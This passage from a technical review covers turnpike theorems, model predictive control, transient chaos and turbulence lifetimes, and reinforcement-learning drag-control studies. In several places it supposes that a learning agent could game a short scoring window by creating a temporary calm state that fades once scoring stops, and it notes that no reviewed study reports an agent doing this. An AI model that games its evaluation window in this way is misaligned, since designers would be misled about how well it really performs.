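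Faulwasser and Grüne sketch a proof that the distorted stretch has a bounded length. It relies on strict dissipativity, which roughly means that every step spent more than ε away from the steady state loses at least some fixed amount, after allowing for any value that the plan runs down or builds up in the state. A plan that goes straight to the steady state and stays there has a bounded total loss. The best plan can't lose more than that, so it can spend only a bounded number of steps that far away. The proof also needs the steady state to be reachable and the value stored in the state to be limited. If a system had an unlimited stock to run down, its leaving arc could last for the whole run.

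The exponential estimate needs stronger assumptions. Trélat and Zuazua prove it for linear systems with quadratic costs, from any starting state to any end state, if the control can steer the system anywhere. For nonlinear systems, *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (Trélat and Zuazua, 2014) proves only a local version, which requires the conditions at both ends, including the value that the objective gives to the final state, to be close to those of the steady state already. The theorem therefore does not cover a large mismatch, although the pattern persists despite one in the fishery example.

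### Changing the end of the plan

One remedy is to add a terminal reward for what is left. In the fishery, a reward of 1.27 per unit of remaining stock removes the leaving arc, because the value of a fish no longer has to fall. The reward has to be about the right size, however. Faulwasser and Grüne also tried a version with a quadratic running cost and a terminal reward of *x*²/2. At its best steady density of 3.64, extra stock lowers future costs by 1 per unit but raises the terminal reward by 3.64 per unit. The leaving arc then goes the other way, and the fleet lets the stock build up at the end, accepting higher running costs.

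Another remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to finish in a given state. Requiring a final density of 2.75 also removes the burst, as long as the fleet has time to reach that density. A constraint at the wrong state creates a leaving arc. In another version, Faulwasser and Grüne set the ideal operating point at a density of 3.64, which is practically a steady state, but required the plan to end at 3, so it had to leave the ideal point near the end.

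Both remedies require knowing either the best steady state or the value of being in it beforehand. If the terminal cost captured the exact value of the future, a short plan would be as good as an endless one. In bootstrapping at a time limit, a learning agent adds its own estimate of future reward when an episode is cut off. This attempts the same remedy with a learned estimate, and it can presumably fail in the same way if the estimate is wrong.

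Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, avoids carrying out the end of a plan instead of changing it. The controller plans over a fixed horizon, applies only the first part, measures the new state and plans again. Suppose the fleet plans one unit of time ahead and replans every tenth of a unit. Each plan ends in a burst of over-fishing, but the fleet replans before reaching it, and the density stays at 2.75 for good. If the fleet instead carried out every plan to the end, it would repeatedly run the stock down and rebuild it, earning an average profit of 4.77.

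This protection fails if the plan is shorter than the leaving arc, because the over-fishing starts immediately. The table gives the result for a fleet that replans continuously.

| Planning horizon | Density the fleet settles at | Lasting profit per unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 or longer | 2.75 | 5.125 |
| 0.20 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.63 | 2.62 |

Making the horizon slightly too short does little harm here, but making it less than half as long as the leaving arc reduces profit by almost half.

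A terminal cost and replanning work well together. In *On the Turnpike Property and the Receding-Horizon Method for Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control*, Breiten and Pfeiffer (2018) used the final state's steady-state value as the terminal cost. They proved that the error between the replanned control and the exact solution of the full problem shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. Their result covers linear systems with quadratic costs and a known model, and it requires a minimum time between plans.

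### How far ahead a controller must plan

Control theorists have also asked how long the planning horizon must be for the controlled system to be stable, meaning that it settles at its target. Grüne, Pannek and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of Unconstrained Nonlinear MPC Schemes with Time Varying Control Horizon*, answered this for receding-horizon control with no terminal cost or constraint. They assumed that the cost is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that the best plan over any horizon costs at most *M* times the lowest possible cost of a single step from the same state. A large *M* means that the system is slow or expensive to bring to its target. If the controller applies one step of each plan, a horizon of *N* steps is enough when

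$$N \;\ge\; 2 + \frac{\ln(M-1)}{\ln M - \ln(M-1)}.$$

This gives 9 steps for *M* = 5 and 23 steps for *M* = 10, and the number grows like *M* ln *M* for large *M*. Stability alone is a weak guarantee, though. With *M* = 10 and 23 steps, their performance formula guarantees only that the total cost will be less than about 60 times the minimum. Guaranteeing a cost within 10% of the minimum takes 45 steps. The controller can guarantee stability with a shorter horizon if it applies more of each plan before replanning. If it applies half of each plan, 14 steps are enough for *M* = 10.

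Discounting makes the requirement stricter. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, combine the discount factor γ, the planning horizon *N* and the error of the model in one stability condition. If the model is perfect, the condition holds when

$$B(1-\gamma) + B^2 e^{-N/B} < 1,$$

where *B* plays the same part as *M* above. For *B* = 10, an undiscounted controller needs 47 steps, and with γ = 0.95 it needs 53. With γ at 0.9 or below, the condition fails at every horizon, because the first term alone is already 1 or more. (The 47 steps are about double the earlier figure for the same system, so this bound is more cautious.) Failing the condition does not prove that a controller is unstable, only that this guarantee is missing.

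However, discounting can cause real instability even in very simple systems. One example is the doubling system, *x*′ = 2*x* + *w*, now with a cost of *x*² + *w*² per step. Without discounting, the best controller shrinks the state by more than half at each step. If γ is below one third, the optimal controller for the discounted cost lets the state grow forever, because control adds to the cost now, while most of the cost of growth comes later. With γ = 0.3, the state grows by 8% per step. *Discounted LQR* (2025) covers near-optimal controllers that do stabilize linear systems of this kind.

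Moldenhauer and colleagues proved that the model error a controller can tolerate need not shrink as the horizon grows. Errors build up along a prediction, and earlier guarantees got worse with longer horizons and failed for an infinite one. The new guarantee avoids this because a stabilizing controller damps old errors while new ones arrive. It requires a model that is exact at the target and whose error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the target and the size of the control.

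### Where the guarantees run out

These stability bounds do not directly cover the fishery, where profit is not a measure of distance from a target. *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC* (2021) gives a stability condition for discounted objectives of this more general type, but states that existing theory does not carry over directly to finite horizons. The available guarantees are weaker for random systems. In *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove recurrence, which means that the state keeps returning to the neighbourhood of its target but may leave it in between.

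Turnpike results are harder to apply to chaotic systems, because most assume a known model and an optimum that is steady or, in some newer work, periodic. In a turbulent flow, the best regime that a controller can reach may instead be a milder form of turbulence, with lower average drag but no fixed state for the plan to approach or leave. Faulwasser and Grüne list stochastic problems among the open ones. When they wrote, economists had established the turnpike property in many particular cases, but there was no general treatment.

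The version of the turnpike theorem that seems to fit chaotic systems best is about decisions instead of states. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, studied Markov decision processes with finitely many states and no discounting. He proved that, under a certain condition, there is a number *K* such that every decision before the last *K* belongs to a policy with the highest long-run average reward. The end of the horizon can distort only the last *K* decisions, though the state can keep fluctuating at random throughout. The condition holds, for example, if the highest average is the same from every starting state and no policy that achieves it makes the system cycle with a fixed period.

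His counterexample shows how the end of a horizon can affect decisions however far away it is. A walker has to cover a given distance and collects a reward for each move. A plain move always covers 2 units and gives a reward of 2. A risky move gives slightly more but sometimes covers 3 units, so its average reward per unit of distance is lower. The plain move is best when the remaining distance is even, but the risky move is best when it is odd, even a million units from the end. With an odd distance, plain moves alone would leave one unit at the finish that is worth nothing, so the walker loses nothing if a risky move uses up that unit earlier.

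Randomness usually destroys such a rhythm, so this failure seems unlikely in a turbulent flow. The size of *K* is a more serious concern. *K* exists by the theorem, but its size in the proof depends on how quickly the gain from one extra step becomes the same from every state. This can take very long in a system that stays in temporary states for a long time, and *K* may then be longer than any episode a designer can practically simulate.

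## Why chaotic systems have long-lived temporary states

In the earlier example, Policy B had a 1-in-200 chance of leaving its good state at every step, however long it had already been there. Many chaotic systems behave this way, even when their equations contain no randomness.

The usual explanation treats each possible state of a system as a point in a very large space. *Transition to Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (Avila, Barkley and Hof, 2023) applies this to fluid in a pipe. Each point represents the velocity of the fluid everywhere in the pipe at one instant, and the changing flow traces a path through the space. An attractor is a set of states that nearby paths approach and never leave. Laminar flow is an attractor made of a single point. On a chaotic attractor, the path wanders unpredictably forever. An attractor's basin of attraction contains all the starting states that lead to it.

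Paths on a chaotic saddle wander as they would on a chaotic attractor, and the motion looks permanent, but every path eventually escapes. A chaotic attractor can become a saddle when it grows until it touches the boundary of its own basin. In simulations of pipe flow with artificially imposed symmetry, this happened at a Reynolds number (mean speed times pipe diameter, divided by kinematic viscosity) of about 1,545. The mean time to escape was inversely proportional to the distance above that value, so just past the threshold, temporary chaos could outlast any run.

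Once turbulence can leak into laminar flow, almost every path ends there and there is only one basin. A boundary called the edge still separates starting states that become laminar directly from those that stay turbulent for a long time first. A path that starts exactly on the edge stays on it and approaches an edge state, which is neither laminar nor fully turbulent. In pipe flow the edge is fractal, so starting states with long and short lifetimes are close together at every scale. Faisst and Eckhardt (2004), in *Sensitive dependence on initial conditions in transition to turbulence in pipe flow*, found that lifetimes varied by a factor of almost four within a 0.03% range of starting amplitudes.

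### The lifetime law

Individual lifetimes are unpredictable, but their statistics are simple. Paths leave a chaotic saddle at a constant rate, so the probability that the system is still in the temporary state at time *t* is

$$P(\text{still in the state at } t) = e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}.$$

Here τ is the mean lifetime, and *t*₀ accounts for the time the state takes to form. The escape rate, 1/τ, is the probability per unit time of leaving. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law. The law holds here because a chaotic path's behavior soon stops depending on how the path began, so a path that has wandered for a long time is no more likely to leave soon than one that has just arrived.

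How long a state has lasted therefore does not help predict when it will end. In one of Faisst and Eckhardt's simulations, turbulence lasted for about 2,000 time units and showed no sign of collapse until the turbulent energy had fallen too low to recover.

A single run much shorter than τ is therefore too short to distinguish a temporary state from a permanent one. If each run lasts a tenth of τ, 90% of runs in a temporary state will end without an escape, compared with 100% in a permanent state. Repeating the test helps, because if the state is temporary, the chance that 30 independent runs of that length all end without an escape is only 5%. A later section covers what can be concluded from runs without a relapse.

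The exponential law does not always hold. Guan and Tao (2025), in *The Onset of Metastable Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, ran more than 14,000 simulations of turbulent patches and found that the law was a good fit above a Reynolds number of about 1,830. At 1,730, hardly any patch collapsed in the first 40 time units, and the lifetimes clustered around a rounded peak. Guan and Tao compare the energy of a patch to a ball in a shaken bowl. Above a Reynolds number of about 1,790, the bowl has a rim, and the patch collapses only when random fluctuations carry the ball over it. Below that value there is no rim, so the energy drifts downwards. There can therefore be some warning before a steadily fading state collapses, but there is least warning for the states that last longest.

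### How long turbulence lasts in a pipe

Physicists measured these lifetimes to settle the old question of whether turbulence in a pipe ever becomes permanent. At Reynolds numbers around 2,000, the turbulence forms short patches called puffs, which travel downstream at about the mean speed of the fluid, so the length of the pipe limits how long they can be observed. A pipe 3,500 diameters long allows about 3,500 time units, where one unit is the time the fluid takes to move one diameter.

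Several groups concluded that the mean lifetime becomes infinite at some critical Reynolds number, but they disagreed about the value. *The critical point of the transition to turbulence in pipe flow* (Mukund and Hof, 2017) lists proposals of 1,750, 1,870 and 2,250. The figure of 1,870 came from *Critical Behaviour in the Relaminarisation of Localised Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (Willis and Kerswell, 2007), whose simulations covered six Reynolds numbers and stopped after 1,000 time units. Willis and Kerswell acknowledged that the chance of escape might instead become extremely small without ever reaching zero.

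Hof, Westerweel and colleagues (2006), in *Finite lifetime of turbulence in shear flows*, had already argued for that alternative. Their pipe was 7,500 diameters long, about ten times the usual length. They found that lifetimes grew exponentially with the Reynolds number over a more than hundredfold range, with no sign of a critical value. NWO-I's *Turbulence has finite lifespan* (2006), a Dutch research funder's account of the work, gives an extrapolation in which a puff in a garden hose at a Reynolds number of 2,400 would die out after about five years, having travelled 40,000 kilometres.

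*Repeller or Attractor?* (Hof, de Lozar and colleagues, 2008) describes a later, much larger experiment with four glass pipes, the longest 3,600 diameters long. The team kept the water temperature steady to within 0.05 °C for days, because a temperature change would alter the viscosity and therefore the Reynolds number. A brief jet through a hole in the wall created each puff. Turbulent water leaves the end of a pipe at a steeper angle than laminar water, so the angle of the outflow showed whether the puff had survived.

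Measurements typically used 500 puffs, and some used as many as 100,000, to make up for the limited length of the pipes. If puffs last 100 million time units on average, only about one in 29,000 decays within 3,500 diameters, but τ can be calculated from that fraction using the lifetime law. The measured escape rates covered eight orders of magnitude and never reached zero. Lifetimes grew even faster than exponentially. The table uses a curve that a later paper fitted to these and other measurements. The last row is an extrapolation.

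| Reynolds number | Mean lifetime (time units) | Distance travelled in a 4 mm pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 90 | 0.4 m |
| 1,900 | 2,500 | 10 m |
| 2,000 | 840,000 | 3.4 km |
| 2,100 | 20 billion | 85,000 km |

Raising the Reynolds number from 1,900 to 2,000, a 5% increase in flow rate, multiplies the lifetime by more than 300. A test long enough to catch nearly every collapse at one speed could miss almost all of them at a slightly higher speed. Hof's group estimated that measuring the escape rate at 2,100 would take 46 years with their equipment.

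So individual puffs never became permanent in the range anyone could measure, but turbulence as a whole can still last because puffs also split. Kerstin Avila, Moxey and colleagues (2011), in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow*, created single puffs in a 15-metre pipe and counted how many arrived downstream. Splitting is memoryless, like decay, but the waiting time for it shortens as the Reynolds number rises. The waiting times for splitting and decay are equal, at around 20 million units, at a Reynolds number of 2,040, give or take 10. Below that value puffs decay faster than they split, while above it they split faster than they decay, so the turbulence persists even though each puff is temporary.

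That estimate ignored interactions between puffs, so Mukund and Hof tested it on trains of puffs. Whenever a puff left the pipe, they created a new one at the entrance. Because a puff's behavior does not depend on its age, this was equivalent to an endless pipe, and the experiment could run for more than 10 million time units. At a Reynolds number of 2,020 all the turbulence eventually disappeared, and at 2,060 it persisted.

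A similar dispute arose over turbulent bands in wide channels. Wu and Song (2026), in *Lifetime of localized turbulence in transitional channel flow*, simulated such bands and found that their mean lifetime rose from the order of 100 time units to nearly 100,000 as the Reynolds number (defined differently for a channel) increased from 630 to 670, but always stayed finite. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed because their observation times differed and they had too few samples. In both disputes, researchers seem to have mistaken a temporary state for a permanent one because they could not watch it for long enough.

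### Calm intervals within turbulence

In the pipe experiments, the temporary state was turbulent and had high drag. An agent rewarded for reducing drag can instead score well during temporary calm states, which turbulence produces without any control. Xi and Graham (2010), in *Active and hibernating turbulence in minimal channel flow*, found such states in a minimal channel, the smallest simulated domain that can sustain turbulence. They called an interval "hibernating" if the friction at one or both walls stayed at least 10% below average for more than 50 time units. One such interval lasted about 200 units. Vortices weaken during hibernation, which ends when new turbulent fluctuations grow. Xi (2019), in *Turbulent drag reduction by polymer additives*, reports that hibernating intervals are about 1,000 time units apart on average in fluid without polymers.

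Long-chain polymers dissolved in the fluid make hibernation more frequent. Xi and Graham used this to test what keeps a hibernating interval going. They took snapshots from a simulation with polymer, removed the polymer's effect and let the flow continue. The flow stayed active if the snapshot was taken before any sign of hibernation, but still went into hibernation if it had already begun to calm down. So whatever starts an interval need not act throughout it, and an agent that controls blowing and suction at the wall might learn to start one.

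Such an agent could look very good in a short episode. In this channel, one of Xi and Graham's time units equals two wall time units, so an episode of 600 wall time units would last 300 of theirs. A single interval of 200 of their units would fill two thirds of the episode. Most uncontrolled episodes of that length would contain no hibernation, so the agent would also look good compared with the uncontrolled flow.

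The gain would be an artifact only if the agent could not repeat it. Adding polymer left each hibernation interval about as long as in plain fluid but shortened the active periods between them, and in one case the long-run drag was 26% lower. An agent that could trigger hibernation repeatedly would get a lasting benefit, even though each interval is temporary. Xi and Graham suggested that active control might hold a flow in hibernation.

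### The smallest push back to laminar flow

Hibernation appears to bring the flow close to the edge between laminar and turbulent flow, where a small disturbance can determine whether it becomes laminar or turbulent again. Park and Graham (2015), in *Exact coherent states and connections to turbulent dynamics in minimal channel flow*, note that hibernating turbulence is closely related to an edge state at low Reynolds numbers in a minimal channel.

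A controller can also bring turbulence closer to the edge. In opposition control, the wall blows or sucks fluid to counter the motion just above it. *Phase-space dynamics of opposition control in wall-bounded turbulent flows* (Ibrahim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) simulated this in small domains at low Reynolds numbers. Stronger control moved the turbulent state nearer the edge and greatly shortened its lifetime. Such a controller reduces drag while the turbulence lasts and also makes a full return to laminar flow more likely.

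Buzhardt and Graham (2025), in *Identifying efficient routes to laminarization*, looked for the smallest disturbance that takes a turbulent flow directly to laminar flow. They used a nine-variable model of a shear flow, at a setting where its turbulence is permanent. From the turbulent state nearest to laminar flow, this disturbance had a size of about 0.014, about three times the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the laminar flow turbulent.

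The two disturbances had quite different directions. The one that triggered turbulence was almost purely a pair of vortices aligned with the flow. The one that best ended it barely involved those vortices and combined several other motions, the largest of them fully three-dimensional. Buzhardt and Graham think this may help explain why learned controllers can outperform methods that simply oppose the vortices. The idea is plausible, but a nine-variable model leaves out most of what happens in a real turbulent flow.

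Their search of this chaotic system also produced an episode horizon artifact, though it used an optimizer rather than a learning agent. The optimizer looked for disturbances that left the flow as close as possible to laminar after a fixed 250 time units, and disturbances of size 0.012 and 0.013 seemed to succeed. When Buzhardt and Graham extended the runs to 800 units, neither disturbance turned out to produce a true direct return to laminar flow.

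### Growth before decay

Two of the best disturbances that Buzhardt and Graham found, for different turbulent starting states, first carried the flow further from the laminar state. Early movement can be misleading even in a system with no chaos. A system is linearly stable if every sufficiently small disturbance eventually dies out, but the disturbance may grow a great deal first. This is transient growth, and two variables are enough to produce it:

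$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} v \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v \\ s \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let *v* be the strength of vortices aligned with the flow, and *s* the strength of streaks, which are the bands of fast and slow fluid that the vortices create as they move fluid to and from the wall. Left alone, vortices decay at 1% per time unit and streaks at 2%. Starting from *v* = 1 and *s* = 0, the streaks follow

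$$s(t) = 100\left(e^{-0.01t} - e^{-0.02t}\right).$$

They peak at 25 after 69 time units, when the energy of the disturbance (*v*² + *s*²) is about 625 times its starting value. They do not fall below 1 until about time 460. Anyone who watched only the first 60 units would conclude that the system was unstable.

A short run can also make a disturbance look nearly gone when it is about to grow back. Starting from *v* = −0.5 and *s* = 10, the vortices quickly cancel the streaks. After 18 time units, *s* is zero and the disturbance is 96% smaller than at the start. But the vortices are still there, and they build streaks of the opposite sign. By time 88 the disturbance is 4% larger than at the start, and after that it fades for good. A controller scored only on the first 18 time units would appear to have solved the problem.

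This happens because the two patterns that decay at a fixed rate without changing shape point in directions less than one degree apart. A disturbance with *v* = 1 and *s* = 0 is the difference between two such patterns, each about 100 times as large. They cancel at first, but one decays faster than the other, so they stop cancelling. Avila, Barkley and Hof report that in pipe flow, the amplification of weak vortices into streaks is proportional to the Reynolds number. If the streaks become strong enough, they break up into turbulence, and the eventual decay that the linear equations predict never happens.

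### When relaminarization lasts

Calculations have found that laminar pipe flow is linearly stable up to a Reynolds number of 10 million. Laminar flow therefore cannot spontaneously become turbulent, as *Phase Transition to Turbulence via Moving Fronts* (2024) points out, although turbulence can collapse into laminar flow by chance. Once the flow is fully laminar, it can stay that way until a large enough disturbance arrives. But a hibernating interval can end without one, because the flow is still turbulent and regenerates its own vortices.

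How long laminar flow lasts in practice depends on the equipment. In the nineteenth century, Osborne Reynolds delayed the onset of turbulence from a Reynolds number of about 2,000 to 13,000 by calming the water at the inlet, and later experimenters kept pipe flow laminar up to 100,000. The disturbance needed to trigger turbulence shrinks as the flow gets faster, and for some types of disturbance it shrinks in inverse proportion to the Reynolds number. A simulation with no outside noise would keep the flow laminar indefinitely, so the designer would have to add disturbances, because running it for longer would not reveal how fragile the result was.

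Laminar flow between flat walls is linearly stable only below a Reynolds number of about 5,800 (based on the centre speed and half the gap). Above that, even a minute disturbance eventually grows, and the flow needs continued control to stay laminar. Xi and Graham's channel was below the limit, at 3,600, and slightly more elastic polymer than in the 26% case made its flow completely laminar.

A short window can therefore understate a controller's value as well as overstate it. In the first example, Controller B scored 30% because of a calm spell that did not last. If the flow had instead crossed the edge and become laminar, and no later disturbance had been large enough to bring the turbulence back, the drag reduction would have stayed near 70%, more than twice B's score. Both cases could produce the same drag record up to the end of the episode.

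## Simulation experiments on turbulence control

An agent trained on short episodes could learn to push a turbulent flow into a calm state that lasts until scoring stops and then fades. None of the studies reviewed here reports an agent that did this. The possibility is an inference from the fact that small disturbances can start temporary calm states in turbulence, and that researchers train and score agents over windows short enough for one such state to account for much of the score. In the closest documented example, Buzhardt and Graham used an optimizer rather than a learning agent, and it found disturbances that only seemed to end the turbulence.

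Four groups have trained agents to reduce drag in simulated turbulence and then tested them on longer runs, new starting states or larger domains. Three of them used a channel where the agent can blow or suck fluid at every grid point of the wall: Sonoda and colleagues; Guastoni and colleagues; and Beneitez, Cremades and colleagues (2025, *Improving turbulence control through explainable deep learning*). Linot, Zeng and Graham (2023, *Turbulence control in plane Couette flow using low-dimensional neural ODE-based models*) used plane Couette flow, in which fluid fills the gap between two walls that move in opposite directions. Their agent had much less control over the flow because it had only two slot jets on one wall, and whenever one jet blew, the other sucked by the same amount.

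All four groups trained in a minimal channel or its Couette equivalent because training takes hundreds or thousands of episodes. Even in a domain this small, 100 episodes took Beneitez's group about 96 hours on four processors.

| Study | Training episode | Tests | Small domain | Larger domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoda and colleagues | 600 wall time units | Longer runs, a second starting state, a channel with about 12 times the wall area | Laminar flow under two of four policies, but not from every start | 27–35% less drag, no laminar flow |
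| Guastoni and colleagues | 3,000 actions (1,500–1,800 wall time units) | 6 starting states, a channel with about 9 times the wall area | 43% less drag | 30% less drag |
| Beneitez and colleagues | 3,000 actions (about 1,600 wall time units), or until drag fell by more than 55% | 50 starting states in the small channel, 150 in one with about 9 times the wall area | 34–37% less drag | 21–34% less drag |
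| Linot and colleagues | 300 Couette time units | 900 Couette time units, 25 starting states | 21 of 25 flows became laminar | No test |

A Couette time unit is the time a wall takes to move half the width of the gap, so it differs from a wall time unit. The drag reduction percentages aren't directly comparable either, because Linot's group counted only the drag above the laminar level. A fully laminar flow therefore counts as a 100% reduction on their scale but 73.9% in the channel Guastoni's group used.

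### Longer and shorter episodes

Sonoda's group warned against episodes that cover only the initial transient, but they also saw a drawback to long ones. The longer the episode, the more the training favours the settled flow, and the policy may then handle the transient badly. They recommended an episode that covers the whole passage from the uncontrolled flow to the settled flow under control. Because the length of that passage depends on the policy, they thought a designer could find the right episode length only by trial and error.

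Guastoni and colleagues tested the effect of episode length directly. They had chosen 3,000 actions per episode to include the transient, which takes about 500 wall time units, and a substantial period after it. They then repeated the training with 2,000 and 1,000 actions. The longer episodes gave no significant advantage in drag reduction. Learning with long episodes seemed faster at first only because each episode contained more actions.

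This is the best available evidence against the worry that short episodes produce transient exploits, but it is not conclusive. The shortest episodes lasted 500 to 600 units, about as long as the transient, so the experiment did not include the very short episodes that Sonoda's group had warned about. It also compared drag during training, not finished policies on one long run. A 600-unit episode would not show whether a policy's gains fade after 600 units.

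When the finished policy took control, drag rose sharply for a short time, then fell to a lasting level 43% below normal. Short-sighted agents avoid such an initial rise, and in a very short evaluation the policy would have scored worse than doing nothing. The drag reduction was consistent across the six starting states tested, so it was unlikely to be luck. Learning was less reliable because it depended strongly on the starting state used in training, and some training runs produced no useful policy.

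Beneitez and colleagues had the opposite problem, which was that an episode could run too long. The flow in their small channel sometimes became laminar during training. Once a flow is well on its way to becoming laminar, the agent's actions barely affect the outcome, but the agent would still collect very large rewards. The researchers therefore ended an episode as soon as drag had fallen by more than 55%.

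Stopping the simulation at a 55% drag reduction keeps the agent from learning to value irrelevant actions, but the flow is not yet laminar at that point, and no one can see whether it would have become turbulent again. Also, if the software treats the stop as a real ending with no reward after it, the agent loses all future reward by crossing the 55% line, so the best policy may be to keep the reduction just below it. Bootstrapping at the cut-off would avoid this second problem.

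Their testing was more careful than most. During training they kept whichever policy did best from a single new starting state, which alone would risk the selection effect described in the first section. They then tested the chosen policies on 50 more starting states and left about the first 500 units out of the average, so a policy chosen because of one lucky run would have lost its lead in these tests.

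### How far ahead the agents looked

Discounting may explain why episode length made so little difference. Sonoda's group trained an agent that could change its action every 0.6 wall time units, with a discount factor of 0.99 per action. By the usual rule, it planned about 100 actions ahead, or 60 wall time units, which is a tenth of the episode. That is little more than one Lyapunov time, based on the figure of 48 units for a slightly higher Reynolds number. If the agents of Guastoni's group discounted at a similar rate, tripling the episode length would hardly have changed their objective.

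For such an agent, a reward 400 units away counts for about a thousandth of a reward now. It would have almost no reason to prepare a calm spell that far ahead, so this training would be unlikely to produce controller B, the invented controller from the first section. But the agent would also find it hard to tell a temporary calm spell from a permanent one. The next 200 units carry 96% of the total weight, so a calm spell of that length is worth almost as much to it as laminar flow that lasts forever. If such agents learn transient exploits at all, the exploits will more likely start a short calm spell quickly than prepare slowly for a late one.

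The end of the episode gave this agent no special reason to seek last-minute gains either. At each update, the learning algorithm moves its estimate of an action's value towards

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

which is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. As Sonoda and colleagues write the rule, it makes no exception for the last step, so the estimate always includes reward that would come after the cut-off. In this set-up the episode length mainly determines which states of the flow the agent practises on.

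The researchers' own measure of progress was more vulnerable to temporary calm. They plotted the average friction over the last 100 units of each 600-unit episode and examined the policy from the best episode of each training run. Leaving out the first 500 units keeps most of the transient out of the score, but a late calm spell can still inflate it. Controller B is calm from unit 400 to unit 600, so it would have scored 70% on this measure, seven times its lasting performance.

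In *DNS-based predictive control of turbulence*, Bewley, Moin and Temam (2001) tested a controller with the full equations and complete knowledge of the flow, which optimized the blowing and suction over a finite prediction horizon. In some cases the flow became laminar and drag fell by more than 50%, but only with a prediction horizon of at least about 25 wall time units. Controllers that optimized over a vanishingly short horizon did far worse. The method takes much too much computation for practical use, since the controller has to simulate the flow repeatedly to choose its actions, but it indicates what this type of control can achieve.

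The horizon of 25 units is about half a Lyapunov time, surprisingly short for such a large effect. Sonoda and colleagues put the practical upper limit at around 100 units, because the equations that trace a change in drag back to earlier actions are unstable. Their own agent's horizon of 60 units falls between these two figures, so the agent probably looked far enough ahead to find a route to laminar flow. The scoring period is a separate choice. A controller can plan 25 units ahead for as long as it runs, but a score over 25 units would cover only a small part of the initial transient.

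The agent of Linot's group had a much longer horizon relative to the Lyapunov time. It also used a discount factor of 0.99 and chose an action every 5 Couette time units, which gives a horizon of about 500 units. That is about ten times the uncontrolled flow's Lyapunov time of 48 units, and longer than the agent's 300-unit episodes.

### Control or coincidence

After training, Sonoda and colleagues let four policies run past 600 time units in the small channel. The policies came from neural networks that differed only in their activation functions. All four reduced drag more than opposition control did, and two of them, R18 and T18, made the flow laminar. From another starting state, the policies again did better than opposition control, but the flow did not always become laminar.

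Sonoda's group did not claim the laminar flow as a success. Turbulence in a minimal channel is intermittent even without control, so they considered it difficult to tell whether the control had caused the change. Every training episode had started from the same turbulent field, which makes coincidence a serious possibility. Uncontrolled runs of the same length would have shown how often the flow becomes laminar by itself.

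Linot and colleagues simulated 25 new starting states for 900 time units under several forms of control. Without control, only a few of the flows became laminar. Random use of the jets raised the average drag by 4%, so merely disturbing the flow did not help. With the trained agent in control, 21 of the 25 flows became laminar, too many to be explained by the few that would have done so naturally.

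The agent achieved this even though it had never trained on the full simulation. To save time, Linot's group trained it on a learned model that describes the flow with 25 variables instead of about 100,000. The model predicts an individual flow accurately for only about one Lyapunov time, but it reproduces the long-run statistics well. Training on it was 440 times faster per episode. A second agent, trained on the full simulation, made 23 of the 25 flows laminar, and a version of the first agent that could sense only the friction at one wall did so for 20. With 25 runs each, these differences are too small to rank the three agents.

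Turbulence near a wall regenerates itself through streaks of slow and fast fluid, and this small domain has room for about one slow streak. In about half of the runs that became laminar, the agent unexpectedly produced two. In the example that Linot's group describe in detail, it drew the existing streak over to one of the jets, broke it up, and then gave a strong push that formed two slow streaks side by side. Streaks that narrow cannot sustain themselves, because viscosity wears them away faster than the turbulence can renew them.

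Linot and colleagues then started a simulation from the double-streak state with the control off, and the flow still became laminar. Laminar Couette flow is linearly stable at every Reynolds number, so in a simulation without outside noise it lasts indefinitely. The agent had therefore used a temporary state to reach a permanent one, and the benefit no longer depended on the agent, which is the reverse of an episode horizon artifact.

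Laminar flow would also last in the channel that Guastoni's group simulated, because its Reynolds number of 3,273 is well below the stability limit of about 5,800. Without outside noise, the only temporary state that could raise the score there is an incomplete return to laminar flow.

### Lifetimes under control

The runs of Linot's group also allow a rough estimate of how much faster the agent ended turbulence than opposition control did. The group took its figures for opposition control from Ibrahim and colleagues, who had earlier simulated it in Couette flow at several strengths. The probability that the flow was still turbulent after 900 time units was 0.77 when the wall velocity was a tenth of the velocity it was meant to counter, 0.72 at a fifth, 0.69 at half and 0.42 at full strength. Under the agent, 4 of 25 flows were still turbulent, a probability of 0.16.

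If turbulence ends at a constant rate, as the lifetime law assumes, the mean lifetime τ follows from the probability *P* of surviving for 900 units:

$$\tau = \frac{-900}{\ln P}.$$

This gives about 3,400 time units under the weakest opposition control, 1,040 under the strongest and 490 under the agent.

The calculation assumes that the escape rate is constant from the moment control begins, but a flow needs some time to become laminar. If no flow could become laminar in the first 200 time units, the last two lifetimes would be about 810 and 380, although their ratio would still be about 2.1. The calculation also assumes that no flow becomes turbulent again after becoming laminar. Finally, the comparison assumes that both groups simulated the same flow. Linot and colleagues describe the domain as the same, but Ibrahim's group lists different dimensions.

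The small number of runs adds uncertainty. Turbulence survived in 4 of 25 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 290 to 880 units for the turbulence's mean lifetime under the agent's control. If the true survival probability were 0.42, as under full opposition control, 4 or fewer survivals would occur in only about one in 180 such experiments. The agent therefore probably did end the turbulence faster than opposition control, provided that the two flows are comparable. It used two jets on one wall, while opposition control acts on the whole of both walls.

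The choice of horizon has an odd effect on these results. The table shows how many flows would still be turbulent after runs of different lengths, estimated from the same lifetimes.

| Length of run | Weakest opposition control | Full opposition control | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92% | 75% | 54% |
| 900 | 77% | 42% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 42% | 6% | 0.2% |

After 300 units, the length of a training episode, more than half of the flows under the finished agent would still be turbulent. Most of the benefit comes later, so a score taken over a short period understates it. Over 900 units, the agent reduced the excess drag by 48%. A simple calculation using a mean turbulence lifetime of 490 units gives reductions of 54% over 900 units and 84% over 3,000, compared with turbulence that never ends. This calculation ignores any effect the agent has on drag while the flow is still turbulent.

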